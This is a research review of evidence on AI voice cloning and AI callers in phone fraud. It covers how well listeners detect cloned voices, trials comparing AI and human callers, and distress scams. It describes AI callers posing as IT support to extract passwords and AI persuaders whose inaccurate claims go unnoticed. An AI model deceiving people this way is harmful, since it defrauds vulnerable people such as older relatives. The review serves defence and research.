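Some of these researchers have a stake in the subject. Farid co-founded a company that develops tools to detect AI-generated content, and Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech. Both teams have published their data, so others can check the results.

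### What changes on a real call

The listeners in the naturalness tests knew that some of the voices were fake and could give them their full attention. Barrington and colleagues expect people on real calls to pay less attention to the voice and be easier to fool, which is plausible. But the evidence on how much a warning helps is mixed. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), Malinka and colleagues (2024) found that telling people about possible fakes affected how well they recognised them. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, varied the share of fakes that people encountered and found no significant effect on how well they told fake speeches from real ones.

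Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, warned some of their 47 listeners that a malicious group was targeting a platform's users and told the others that they were evaluating a promising new technology. The framing had no overall effect on accuracy. However, both groups were listening for fakes, unlike someone who answers the phone without suspecting anything.

Erscoi and Kinnunen also report that listeners detected fully synthetic speech at below-chance levels, but the scoring understates how well they did. Listeners marked the suspicious parts of each clip, and the researchers scored each 0.2-second segment separately. A listener who correctly flagged one odd moment in a ten-second fake would have been marked wrong for most of the clip.

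Sound quality probably matters too. A traditional phone line cuts off the highest and lowest frequencies of a voice, which removes some of the flaws that might give a clone away, but also part of what makes a real voice recognisable. *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices* summarises experiments in which people were worse at recognising voices they knew when the sound was filtered or otherwise altered. A poor line may therefore help the fraudster by giving the victim a reason to ignore small differences from the real voice. None of the tests in the table played its clips over a phone line.

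None of these studies frightened the listener, either. Erscoi and Kinnunen showed people pleasant or unpleasant pictures before each clip, which made no overall difference, but a picture doesn't frighten someone the way a daughter sobbing on the phone does.

Talking to the caller could help a victim recognize a cloned voice. Barrington and colleagues found that longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge, and tried to separate the two effects in a follow-up with 30 people. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined both. The differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers could not tell how much was due to length alone. They suggest asking open-ended questions to keep the caller talking. Mai and colleagues found no clear benefit from length when people heard single clips of 2 to 11 seconds, but a phone call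 can last much longer.

Almost all of this evidence comes from software that reads text aloud. No published listening test seems to have used live voice conversion on a phone call. A victim who listens for robotic delivery on such a call may hear nothing wrong.

Sometimes it hardly matters whether the victim notices that a voice is artificial, because the fraudster can pose as a bank's automated service. Some of Bhatti's listeners assumed that banks use automated voices. In Lavan's test, people rated generic AI voices slightly more trustworthy than real ones (58 against 54 out of 100), although they could often tell in another task which voices were artificial.

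### Listeners who know the speaker

For distress scams, the most important question is how well people can detect clones of their own relatives' voices. Nobody seems to have published that figure, but existing studies address different, closely related questions.

Lavan and colleagues point out that people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool them. Chen and colleagues' finding about long recordings supports this, since a clone made from a short sample reproduces the sound of a voice better than the person's habits of speech.

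*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* offers some evidence that people who know a speaker may hear something in a clone that strangers miss. Researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, and 47 of these people then rated clones and recordings of themselves and their friend. They rated the clones lower than the real recordings, or about the same, on trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence. A control group of 47 strangers tended to rate the clones higher. The study measured impressions of the voices, not whether listeners could recognise a clone as fake.

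*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) gave an on-screen character the cloned voice of someone the participants knew. Many recognised the voice but said it differed from the original. They had time and no emergency to deal with, whereas a fraud victim who notices that her grandson sounds odd can blame it on tears or a bad line.

Familiarity can also mislead. CREST's *Synthetic celebs fabricated family*, an article by the doctoral researcher Hope McVean, gives preliminary results from 120 listeners. They identified 63% of the AI clips of Donald Trump and about 73% of those of Linus Sebastian, an internet personality with a smaller following. One listener judged a clip genuine because the speaker was an "idiot". McVean suggests that strong feelings about a person can distract listeners from the voice. With only two speakers, the difference could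 equally come from clone quality, and the article doesn't give the accuracy for real clips, so readers can't calculate d-prime. McVean plans to test family and friends next.

Groh and colleagues found that people had more trouble detecting fake political speeches when speech software generated the audio than when a voice actor recorded it. This suggests that a clone can fool listeners better than a human mimic can, at least when the voice is a politician's.

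*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) reports the test most like a real scam. The researchers staged calls in cloned voices, from trusted numbers, among seven pairs of relatives or friends, and found the calls highly persuasive. But the sample was small, and the familiar number may have persuaded people as much as the voice did.

### Age and language

Most of these tests included few old people. Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age among players aged 18 to 49, but older players did worse in the 2021 version of their game. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77, whose average age was 35. Of the 1,258 listeners who answered Tang and Groh's questionnaire, six were 65 or older. Lavan and colleagues, who tested nobody over 65, cite a 2023 study by Herrmann in which older adults were less sensitive to AI-generated speech than younger ones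 and thought it sounded more natural. So these tests don't show that age makes little difference among the grandparents whom distress scammers call.

Language has made little difference so far. Mai's Mandarin speakers were less than two points more accurate than the English speakers, a gap that could easily be chance. Native English speakers had an advantage in the 2021 game but no significant one in 2026. However, Lavan's British listeners were more likely to judge a voice human if it had a British accent, and this effect did not differ consistently between real and synthetic voices.

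### Practice and training

Practice helps a little when people are told after each answer whether they were right. Players in the 2026 game were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% of the time after more than 15. Improvement stopped after about 20 rounds. Practice may not explain all of that gain, because most players quit early and those who stayed may have been better to begin with.

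Mai and colleagues found that listeners without feedback didn't improve over 20 clips, and replaying a clip didn't help. Playing people five labelled fakes beforehand raised their score by about four points on a measure that also accounted for their confidence. Hearing a real and a fake version of the same sentence helped far more, and listeners then picked out the fake 85.6% of the time, but a victim on the phone hears only one version.

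General awareness courses seem to help even less. Nine of Bhatti's 22 listeners had attended a cybersecurity awareness programme, and they got an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong, compared with 10 for the whole group. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and their courses may not have covered synthetic voices.

It is also unclear what a course should tell people to listen for. In Barrington's naturalness test, listeners most often mentioned inflection and accent. Across the naturalness and identity tests, they mentioned background noise 79 times, but its level had no significant effect on how well they did. In Mai's test, people gave the same reasons, such as pauses and intonation, whether they were right or wrong.

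Training that only makes people more suspicious also makes them more likely to distrust genuine callers. At the error rates in the 2026 game, someone who judged every caller by ear would mistake more than a third of the genuine ones for fakes, including relatives who need help.

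## Does an AI caller persuade people as well as a human caller?

An AI caller probably persuades people about as well as a competent human caller if the call is short and the listener doesn't realise the caller is a machine. Otherwise it does worse. In a debt-collection trial, AI callers brought in about two-thirds as much money as humans on the first day. In a sales trial, they sold as much as proficient staff, but only about a fifth as much when they said at the start that they were machines. A gang could make up for a shortfall of a third by placing 50% more calls.

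Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a current AI caller and human callers phone strangers and ask for money. The evidence comes instead from recorded scam calls, a role-play and calls made by legitimate companies.

### Recorded scam calls

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,100 people, representative of US adult internet users, to 37 conditions. Each person heard one recording or read one transcript, rated the caller, and said whether they would do what the caller asked. The recordings used voices from six AI systems (Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs) and, for comparison, human speakers.

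Participants who heard a harmless call found Sesame's voice and a voice cloned with ElevenLabs as human as a real person's. Scam calls got worse ratings than harmless ones, including for how trustworthy and how human the caller seemed. This was also true when people only read the transcript, so the request itself aroused suspicion.

Across the five scams, the stated compliance rate was 16.5%, counting both people who answered "yes" and people who answered "unsure". Someone who is unsure may well hang up, so the share who would definitely comply is lower, possibly much lower.

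Heiding and colleagues compared the scams by their odds ratios. The odds are the share of people who comply divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio divides the odds for one scam by the odds for another. The scam with a sister in distress, in a cloned voice, had a compliance rate of 36.1% and an odds ratio of 5.33 against a scam about a MasterCard account. Together these imply a rate of about 10% for the MasterCard scam:

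odds for the sister scam = 36.1% ÷ 63.9% = 0.565

odds for the MasterCard scam = 0.565 ÷ 5.33 = 0.106

rate for the MasterCard scam = 0.106 ÷ 1.106 = 9.6%

| Scam | Odds ratio against the MasterCard scam | Rate implied by the odds ratio | Reported rate ("yes" or "unsure") |
|---|---|---|---|
| MasterCard account | 1 | 10% | – |
| Gmail account support | No significant difference | – | – |
| Request for a donation | About 3 | 24% | 32.6% with a human voice |
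| Police call about a grandparent scam | 3.1 | 25% | 24.1% with a human voice |
| Sister in distress | 5.33 | – | 36.1% with a cloned voice |

The implied rates assume that the researchers did not adjust the odds ratios for other factors. The sister's voice was a clone, but presumably of someone no participant had met, so her 36.1% reflects the story more than the effect of a familiar voice.

In the donation scam, the human speaker's 32.6% was above the implied average of 24%, which suggests that the AI voices did about a quarter worse. This evidence is weak because the average may include people who read a transcript, and the one human speaker may have been unusually persuasive.

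Heiding and colleagues report that the best AI voices, especially Sesame, performed about as well as humans in many comparisons and sometimes slightly better. But their experiment was too small to detect modest differences between individual voices. Each of the 37 conditions had about 110 people, and at a compliance rate of 16.5%, two groups of that size must differ by about ten percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. The result therefore doesn't rule out a human advantage as large as the one in the donation scam.

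The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive the listener found the caller, whether or not the listener thought the caller was human. This doesn't prove that a more persuasive delivery would make more people comply, because listeners answered questions about persuasiveness and compliance for the same recording. Someone inclined to help a crying sister will probably also call her persuasive.

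Listeners identified 70.3% of the AI voices as AI, but they recognised human voices as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the recording. If "human" and "AI" were the only possible answers, they judged about 30% of the AI voices to be human, a higher rate than for the least convincing real person. Their d-prime, which measures how well they told real voices from synthetic ones, would then be between about −0.2 and 0.4, where 0 means they couldn't tell them apart. Most listeners were suspicious of every caller, and those who used AI often were no better at spotting it than those who never used it.

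### A live AI caller

Figueiredo and colleagues tested live conversations in a role-play in which their AI caller, ViKing, phoned each volunteer three times. The volunteers played a company secretary and had a sheet of public and sensitive information. In two of the calls, ViKing posed as a courier or a potential business partner and asked only for public information.

In the remaining call, placed at a random point in the sequence, ViKing tried to get one of three secrets. It posed as the head of a partner company to get the chief executive's direct phone number, as IT support to get the secretary's username and password, or as the personnel department to get the secretary's social security number. Of the 240 volunteers, 124 (52%) gave the secret away.

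The volunteers came in four waves of 60, and each wave got a stronger warning than the last.

| What the instructions said | Any secret | Phone number | Social security number | Password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 77% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Also: do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 58% | 85% | 50% | 40% |
| Also: examples of sensitive information, such as direct phone numbers and passwords | 38% | 40% | 40% | 35% |
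| Also: criminals have already attacked the company by phone | 33% | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The 77% overstates how persuasive ViKing was. Disclosure of the phone number fell from 85% to 40% once the instructions listed direct phone numbers as sensitive. Before that, many volunteers probably thought that a good secretary should give the number to a partner company's chief executive. The 70% who revealed the password in the first wave are stronger evidence of deception, because people already know that passwords are secret.

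The last warning added little. Twenty of 60 people gave in after it, compared with 23 in the wave before, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Figueiredo and colleagues ran the waves one after another, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the decline.

Of the 116 volunteers who kept the secret, slightly more than half refused outright. Another 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for an email. Three gave false information, and technical faults ended the other attempts. Longer calls succeeded less often. The researchers suggest that a longer call gives people more chances to notice the deception, but a refusal may also lengthen the call because the caller keeps trying.

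ViKing also had trouble when people spelled something out. It often mistook a pause in the middle of a password for the end of the answer, interrupted, and had to ask again. This happened in 45 of the 720 calls. Even so, 46% of the volunteers found the caller mostly or highly credible before they knew it was an AI, and 68% rated their conversations as realistic after learning that it was.

No human caller made the same calls as ViKing, so its results don't show whether an AI caller does better or worse than a person. The secrets were invented, so the volunteers risked nothing by revealing them. They had also been instructed to help callers, which may have made them more compliant than real employees. But real employees may feel more pressure from a caller who claims to be from IT support than volunteers would, since the volunteers will never meet the IT department.

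### Debt collection and sales

The best evidence involving real money comes from an online lender in China that uses both human and AI callers to collect overdue debts. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied cases that began between April 2021 and December 2022. Each month the company took a random tenth of the larger new cases and randomly divided them in half. Human callers handled one half throughout, while AI callers handled the other half from the second to the fifth day after the missed payment, before humans took over. The researchers analysed borrowers who had missed a payment for the second time.

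A study of debt collection calls measured the money collected as a share of the overdue sum, counting later payments at slightly less than their face value. On the first day of calls, the AI callers collected 9 percentage points less than the humans, or a third less. By the fifth day the gap was 12 points, or about a quarter. It narrowed to 2 points by day ten, after humans had taken over from the AI, but was still 0.7 points a year later. Borrowers whom an AI had called first were also one to two points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments.

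The company used only AI callers for most debts below 300 yuan (about $42). Most debts just above that limit went to AI callers for a few days and then to humans. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below and just above the limit and found that the AI callers were 9 points behind after a month and 5 points behind after a year.

Human callers phoned each borrower 29% more often per day, so part of the gap did not come from persuasion. The researchers therefore made a second comparison using only the first call each borrower answered. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI in the first ten seconds, but they talked to it for 28 seconds on average, compared with 47 seconds for a human. About 44% promised the AI they would pay, 21 percentage points fewer than promised a human. The share who paid the same day was 18 points lower for the AI.

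The AI caller recorded a promise only if the borrower agreed to pay that day, while human callers could also record a promise to pay the next day and had a financial incentive to obtain promises. But this difference in counting can't explain why borrowers who had promised a human were also 20 percentage points more likely to pay by the end of the same day than those who had promised the AI. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, and less ashamed to break one.

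An earlier experiment with sales calls had a very different result. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a call from an AI or a human offering what Choi and colleagues describe as an attractive loan renewal. Customers who did not know their caller was an AI bought as often as those who spoke to proficient staff, and four times as often as those who spoke to inexperienced staff.

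Luo and colleagues found that purchases fell by more than 79.7% when the AI caller said at the start that it was a machine. If 10% of customers would have bought from an undisclosed AI, only about 2% would have bought from one that disclosed it was a machine. Customers became curt, calls got shorter, and people judged the caller less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its abilities were the same. The drop was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call or when the customer had previous experience with AI.

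### Newer systems

The largest recent trial of voice agents tested job interviews rather than sales or fraud. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. The researchers attribute this to the AI drawing out more of the information recruiters needed, because its interviews were more consistent across applicants but still responsive.

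Much voice phishing also tries to extract information, so the result suggests that a current AI caller can run a long conversation well enough to get what it asks for. But job applicants want to answer, while a bank customer has good reason not to reveal a password.

An earlier abstract of the trial, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also reports that both groups accepted job offers at similar rates and rated the interviews similarly. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, nearly four in five applicants who could choose preferred the AI, possibly because it was more convenient. Technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and applicants found the AI's voice significantly less natural.

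The marketing company Centerfield analysed 72,767 calls from people seeking car insurance in May and June 2026, and reports that its AI agents matched the quality of its human staff. Its measures of quality included how often the agent transferred the caller, but not how often callers bought insurance. These callers had also phoned the company themselves, unlike the victims of most scam calls. For its outgoing calls, Centerfield says AI helped by increasing the number of conversations, not by being more persuasive.

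Experiments in text chat give AI a larger advantage. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a chat. Some chatted with an AI and others with professional canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more.

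The canvassers had to type, though, and their experience was in talking. In another of the experiments, on policy opinions, the AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while elite competitive debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

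An AI can't use that speed on the phone. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes two minutes to say, and few people would listen that long. It is less clear whether the AI would keep its advantage in donations on a phone call, because the researchers did not repeat the donation experiment at human speed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found no evidence that people acted because they were given more information.

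In the chats, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people barely noticed which partners were making things up. This matters for fraud in any medium, because a fraudster's story consists largely of inaccurate claims. However, a claim about a grandson is easier to check than one about immigration policy, because the victim can phone him.

AI also did better in two smaller studies. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people text for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, and told them that both were human. When the partners then made a request, 46% complied with the AI's and 18% with the human's, a difference of about six people. The researchers were studying romance scams, in which the fraudster spends weeks building trust by text.

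*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports a spoken experiment in which 24 people talked with an AI that tried to change their minds. The AI persuaded them significantly more than a control conversation did. But participants could read a transcript as they listened, and the experiment had no human persuader for comparison.

AI and human agents sold about equally well in chats on real websites. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared a company's AI sales agent with human staff on 20 websites. Of the visitors who engaged with the AI, 11.26% bought something, compared with 11.20% for the humans. Tannenbaum works for the company that makes the agent, but the result is still informative because the purchases were real and the company would have preferred to report that its AI outsold humans.

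### Why the results differ

The four main voice experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

| Study | What people stood to lose | Live conversation | Did people know it was AI? | Age of the system | AI compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Nothing | No | Nobody told them, but most guessed | About 2025 | Best voices about equal |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | Nothing | Yes | Nobody told them | 2023 | No human callers |
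| Choi and colleagues | Their own money | Yes | The voice gave it away | 2021–22 | Up to 12 points worse |
| Luo and colleagues | Their own money, for a loan they might want | Yes | Only if the caller said so | 2019 or earlier | Equal to proficient staff, far worse once disclosed |

How well an AI caller persuades people probably depends most on whether they know it is a machine. Luo's trial used the same AI caller with and without a disclosure, and the disclosure cut sales by four-fifths. The lender's AI callers were not mistaken for people, because their synthetic voice was easy to recognise. A fraudster has good reason to hide that the caller is a machine, so the debt-collection results probably understate how well a modern AI caller would do compared with a human one.

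Heiding's results seem to contradict this, since persuasive callers did well even with listeners who took them for AI. But Heiding's survey participants were only guessing about a recording, while Luo's customers heard the caller say it was an AI. Attitudes may also have softened since 2019, as most of the job applicants who had a choice picked the AI. People may still become less forgiving once they know they are talking to an AI. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, a review of AI voice interviewers, cites a 2024 study in which people seemed to tolerate delays less when they knew the interviewer was an AI.

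The size and nature of the request also matter. Borrowers with good credit scores, who may need only a reminder, eventually repaid the lender's AI callers almost as much as they repaid humans. The long-run gap was largest among borrowers with poor scores, who found it harder to pay. A scam call can resemble either a sales call or a debt collection call. A victim who moves savings to a supposedly safe account expects to benefit, much like Luo's customers. A grandmother who pays her grandson's bail acts out of obligation. If Choi and colleagues are right that people feel less obliged to machines, she should be especially unlikely to pay a caller she recognises as a machine.

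People's predictions of how they would respond to such calls are a poor guide to how they actually respond. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which draws on 14,779 participants, AI changed both people's opinions and their behaviour, including whether they signed real petitions, but the size of the change in opinion did not predict the size of the change in behaviour. Saying "yes" to a recording is closer to behaviour than an opinion is, but the listener still risks nothing. Such answers could overstate or understate how many people would comply, since people may also be too embarrassed to admit in a survey that they would fall for a scam.

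Recorded calls can't show how well an AI caller handles a live conversation. People who listened to Heiding's recordings could not ask a question, talk over the caller or wait through a long pause. Those things mattered in the lender's calls. The software sorted the borrower's replies into seven categories and answered from prepared scripts, and 22% of its calls ended after a long silence. Human callers' conversations varied much more in length, which Choi and colleagues read as a sign that humans adapted better to complicated situations.

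That weakness has probably shrunk the most since then. Modern AI callers no longer depend on prepared scripts, and language models have improved greatly since the November 2023 model that ViKing used. In the debt-collection study, upgrades between August and October 2021, mainly to speech recognition and understanding, increased the AI callers' collections by 3 points, a quarter of the gap. The gap may be smaller still on fraud calls, since many follow a script. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) makes the same point about sales calls, which are easier to automate because they follow a predictable sequence of opening, pitch, objections and close.

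Security firms such as NCC Group could run the missing experiment as part of their authorised attacks on clients. A firm could randomly assign calls to a human specialist or a current AI caller, give both the same story and displayed number, and compare how often each obtains a password reset from people who don't know they are being tested. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 30% to 20% would take about 300 answered calls of each kind, which is feasible at a large company or across several smaller ones.

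## Does a familiar voice make people more likely to comply?

A familiar voice probably makes people more likely to comply, but no published experiment seems to have measured by how much. Distress scams often succeed without a familiar voice, which limits how much cloning can raise their success rate.

To measure how much a cloned voice raises compliance, researchers would randomly divide people into three groups and give them all the same call, with the same displayed number and script, from someone claiming to be a relative. One group would hear a stranger's voice, another a clone of the relative's voice, and the third the real relative, to show the most that a perfect clone could achieve. If 10% of people complied with the stranger and 20% with the clone, about 200 answered calls in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

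To isolate the effect of a familiar voice, a study must compare a relative's cloned voice with a stranger posing as the same relative, because grandparent scammers already posed as relatives before voice cloning existed. Comparing a cloned grandson with an unknown bank clerk would mix the effect of the voice with that of the story.

### Test calls in unfamiliar voices

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) provides a baseline for calls without a familiar voice. In March 2017, the researchers phoned 3,000 work numbers of staff and faculty at Arizona State University, who did not know about the study. A recorded message asked them to press 1 and then enter the last four digits of their Social Security number, which criminals can use for identity fraud. The researchers recorded whether people pressed any digits, but not which ones.

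The researchers tested ten versions of the message on 300 numbers each. In some, the caller claimed to be from the IRS, the US tax authority, and in others from a fictitious university payroll office called "W-2 Administration", after a tax form. The researchers classed people as "possibly tricked" if they entered digits and did not say afterwards that they found the message unconvincing.

| Claimed caller and story | Displayed number | Voice | Possibly tricked |
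|---|---|---|---|
| University, pay withheld | Local, with the office's name | Synthetic, male | 10.3% |
| University, pay withheld | Local | Synthetic, male | 7.0% |
| University, bonus | Local | Synthetic, male | 6.0% |
| IRS, lawsuit | Toll-free | Synthetic, male | 4.0% |
| IRS, lawsuit | Washington, DC | Synthetic, female | 3.3% |
| IRS, lawsuit | Local | Synthetic, male | 2.0% |
| IRS, lawsuit | Washington, DC | Human, male, American accent | 2.0% |
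| IRS, lawsuit | Washington, DC | Human, male, Indian accent | 1.3% |
| IRS, lawsuit | Washington, DC | Synthetic, male | 0.7% |
| IRS, unclaimed tax return | Washington, DC | Synthetic, male | 0.3% |

(The paper prints 1.0% for the Indian accent, but its own counts give four people out of 300, or 1.3%.)

The overall rate was 3.7% of the numbers dialled. The rate among people who heard the message must have been much higher, because most calls went to voicemail.

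The claimed organisation mattered most. The two university messages without a displayed name tricked 39 of 600 people, while the two matching IRS messages tricked 3 of 600. The university messages also came from a local number, but that explains little of the gap, since the IRS message from a local number tricked only 2.0% of people.

The employer's name helped mainly at the start of the call. Of the people who got an IRS message, 4.7% pressed 1 to continue, compared with 17.6% of those who got a university message. Among those who continued, the IRS message did no worse, with 62% entering digits compared with 55% for the university message.

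The paper's abstract names faked caller ID as the key factor, but the evidence for this is weaker than it suggests. Showing the payroll office's name raised the rate only from 7.0% to 10.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, a toll-free number did significantly better than a Washington one.

Voice mattered less, or the experiment was too small to show that it mattered. Six people fell for the recorded human voice and two for the synthetic one, which is not a significant difference. Reliably detecting a difference of that size, 2.0% against 0.7%, would have taken about 1,200 calls with each kind of voice. The difference between the accents was not significant either. Some people who had entered digits said afterwards that they hadn't believed the message, and 27 of them recorded their reasons. Two mentioned the Indian accent and one the synthetic voice. Most said that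 the IRS or the university would never make such a call.

None of the listeners had reason to expect a familiar voice, so Tu's results are a baseline for calls from organisations and are less informative about calls from someone posing as a grandson.

Tu's difficulties help explain why nobody has run the ideal experiment. The university's personnel department objected to the use of its name, the telephone office blocked some of the calls, and complaints led the ethics board to pause the study for about 12 hours. A call that imitates someone's sobbing daughter would cause much more distress than a message about payroll.

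### Test calls in familiar voices

Tu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Aburrous and colleagues, in which women phoned 50 coworkers who knew them and tried to get their online banking usernames and passwords, succeeding with 32%. The women called as themselves, so the voice, manner of speaking and shared history were genuine. A perfect clone probably wouldn't do better with the same request.

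That makes 32% a rough ceiling for a workplace call of this kind. With only 50 people, the true figure could be from about 21% to 46%. The experiment had no calls from strangers, so it doesn't show how much of the 32% came from familiarity.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* describes the experiment most similar to the actual fraud. The researchers cloned the voice of one person in each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, then called the other person from a trusted number. They concluded from their interviews that a cloned voice combined with a trusted number leads people to do what the caller asks. Both the people whose voices were cloned and the people called thought the scam would work especially well in a family emergency, such as an arrest or a car accident.

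The only immediate defence the participants saw was a code word, agreed between relatives or friends, that a scammer could not easily guess. A scammer could clone a voice without knowing the word, so asking for it would still distinguish the clone from the real person. The researchers did not test this suggestion.

Seven calls can show that a clone is able to deceive someone who knows the speaker well, which is useful because nearly all listening tests use strangers. But the sample is too small to estimate how often this happens. Even if all seven people had complied, the true compliance rate among similar people could be as low as about 59%. People who had signed up for a study may also have been more trusting than usual.

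*You Creep! It Really Worked!* also cannot separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the number. When a call appears to come from a brother's phone, the recipient believes it is him before hearing the voice. Some recipients would probably have complied with a stranger who blamed a cold for sounding hoarse. A second set of calls from the same numbers in unfamiliar voices would have tested this, although the researchers would have needed far more than seven pairs.

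### What the cloned sister shows

In the recorded-call experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the highest stated compliance rate, 36.1%, was for the cloned voice of a sister in distress. No participant heard their own sister's voice, so this rate does not isolate the effect of cloning.

The recordings also told different stories. Human speakers read the donation request, which had a stated compliance rate of 32.6%, and the police call about a grandparent scam, which had 24.1%. The sister's rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than the donation request's and 12 points higher than the police call's. With about 110 people per recording, each difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the first could be chance and the second is on the edge of statistical significance. Either difference could come entirely from the story, because a sister begging for help differs from a police officer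 in far more than the technology behind the voice.

The 36.1% figure is better evidence about distress stories than about clones. It suggests that an appeal from a relative can persuade many people even in an unfamiliar voice. But participants presumably had to imagine that the caller was their sister, which could bias the result in either direction. On a real call, a stranger's voice would put some people off immediately. Hearing their real sister might frighten others into paying, even if they felt nothing when they heard a recording.

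A similar experiment could isolate the effect of the cloned voice at little extra cost. Researchers could ask participants to bring a short recording of a sibling, with the sibling's consent, then play half of them the distress story in the sibling's cloned voice and the other half the same story in a stranger's voice. The answers would still be hypothetical, but the groups would differ only in the voice they heard.

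### Voices that resemble the listener's own

Marketing research offers indirect evidence that small changes in a voice can affect compliance. The University of Cincinnati's *How scammers can persuade you with AI* (2026) links to a study by Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor there, on AI voices that resemble the listener's own. She found that the resemblance makes sales pitches and phone scams more persuasive. She told the science magazine Nautilus that similarity in timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch, still mattered after controlling for gender and pitch.

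Close relatives often sound alike, so a clone of someone's brother may benefit from this effect as well as from recognition. But the finding is about voices that resemble the listener's own, so it doesn't show how people respond to the voice of someone they love, or how often they would pay a grandson's bail. A voice too close to the listener's own might also seem creepy, according to the interview, but none of the voices in the experiments were that close.

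### Distress scams without a clone

The grandparent scam was common enough by 2018 that AARP, a US organisation for older people, warned about it in *Grandparent Scams Take Advantage of Your Love for Your Family*. AARP has since updated the article to cover AI. Scammers also run a version by text message, without using a voice.

Phone scams can be just as lucrative when the fraudster poses as someone whose voice the victim has never heard. Notebookcheck reports that German police recorded 4,646 cases of callers posing as police officers in 2025, with losses of €49.5 million. The average loss was about €10,700 per case, compared with €10,200 for grandparent scams and shock calls. The figures don't include the number of calls made, so it is unclear which kind of call succeeds more often.

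Distress scammers also need to imitate the relative only briefly, because other voices can take over the call. Gary Schildhorn, who told a US Senate committee about his experience in November 2023, first heard what sounded like his son Brett, crying and saying he had been in a car accident that had injured a pregnant woman. Someone posing as a lawyer called Barry Goldstein then took over, followed by supposed court officials, who gave Schildhorn two hours to wire $9,000 for bail.

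According to Notebookcheck, callers respond to awkward questions with tears, time pressure and a handover to a supposed lawyer. These tactics give the victim less time to notice that the voice is wrong.

Schildhorn is nevertheless convinced that he heard a clone of Brett's voice, and testified that "it was the exact cadence with which he speaks". A clone made from a short sample would probably not capture cadence well, so the fraudsters may have had a long recording of Brett, or Schildhorn may have filled in the cadence from memory. Nobody can now tell which, as with the Swiss shock calls that the NCSC describes.

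Schildhorn discovered the fraud by contacting his family, not by listening more closely. The calls stopped while he was driving to the bank, which gave him time to think. He phoned his daughter-in-law, and soon afterwards his son appeared on a video call, unharmed. That check would have exposed the fraud however convincing the voice was, and would have worked equally well against a human actor.

### How much a clone could add

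Some people who hear a stranger pose as their grandson pay anyway. Others refuse for reasons unrelated to the voice. They know about the scam, for example, or their grandson is sitting next to them. A clone makes no difference to either group. It can only win over people who would have paid if the voice had sounded right:

uplift = share who refuse only because of the voice × share of those whom the clone convinces

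Listeners accepted a clone as the same person as a real recording 59% of the time in Tang and Groh's identity test and 83% of the time in Barrington and colleagues' test. If 20 in every 100 people refuse only because of the voice, cloning would raise the success rate by roughly 12 to 17 percentage points, compared with one or two points if only 2 in 100 do. Nobody has measured that share, and close relatives may well reject more clones than the strangers in those tests did.

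That share probably depends mostly on how much of the voice the victim hears. When the "grandson" sobs a few words and hands the phone to a "lawyer", few people hear enough to reject the voice, so cloning probably adds little to the fraud's success and may add almost nothing. If the "grandson" has to talk for five minutes, hardly anyone would mistake a stranger's voice for his. Real-time voice conversion could then account for most of the fraudster's success, if the fraudster can also imitate how the grandson talks and knows enough about the family.

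A cloned voice may be most persuasive when the victim knows the real speaker only moderately well. *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, a study of deepfake fraud victims, found that they relied heavily on familiar voices and social context instead of checking who was calling. They believed impersonations of moderately familiar people more readily and checked them less often, so they took longer to discover the deception. An employee who speaks to the chief executive twice a year might recognise the voice but not know it well enough to spot a fake, and might hesitate to call back. The study covered people who had already been deceived, so it doesn't show how many others saw through similar calls.

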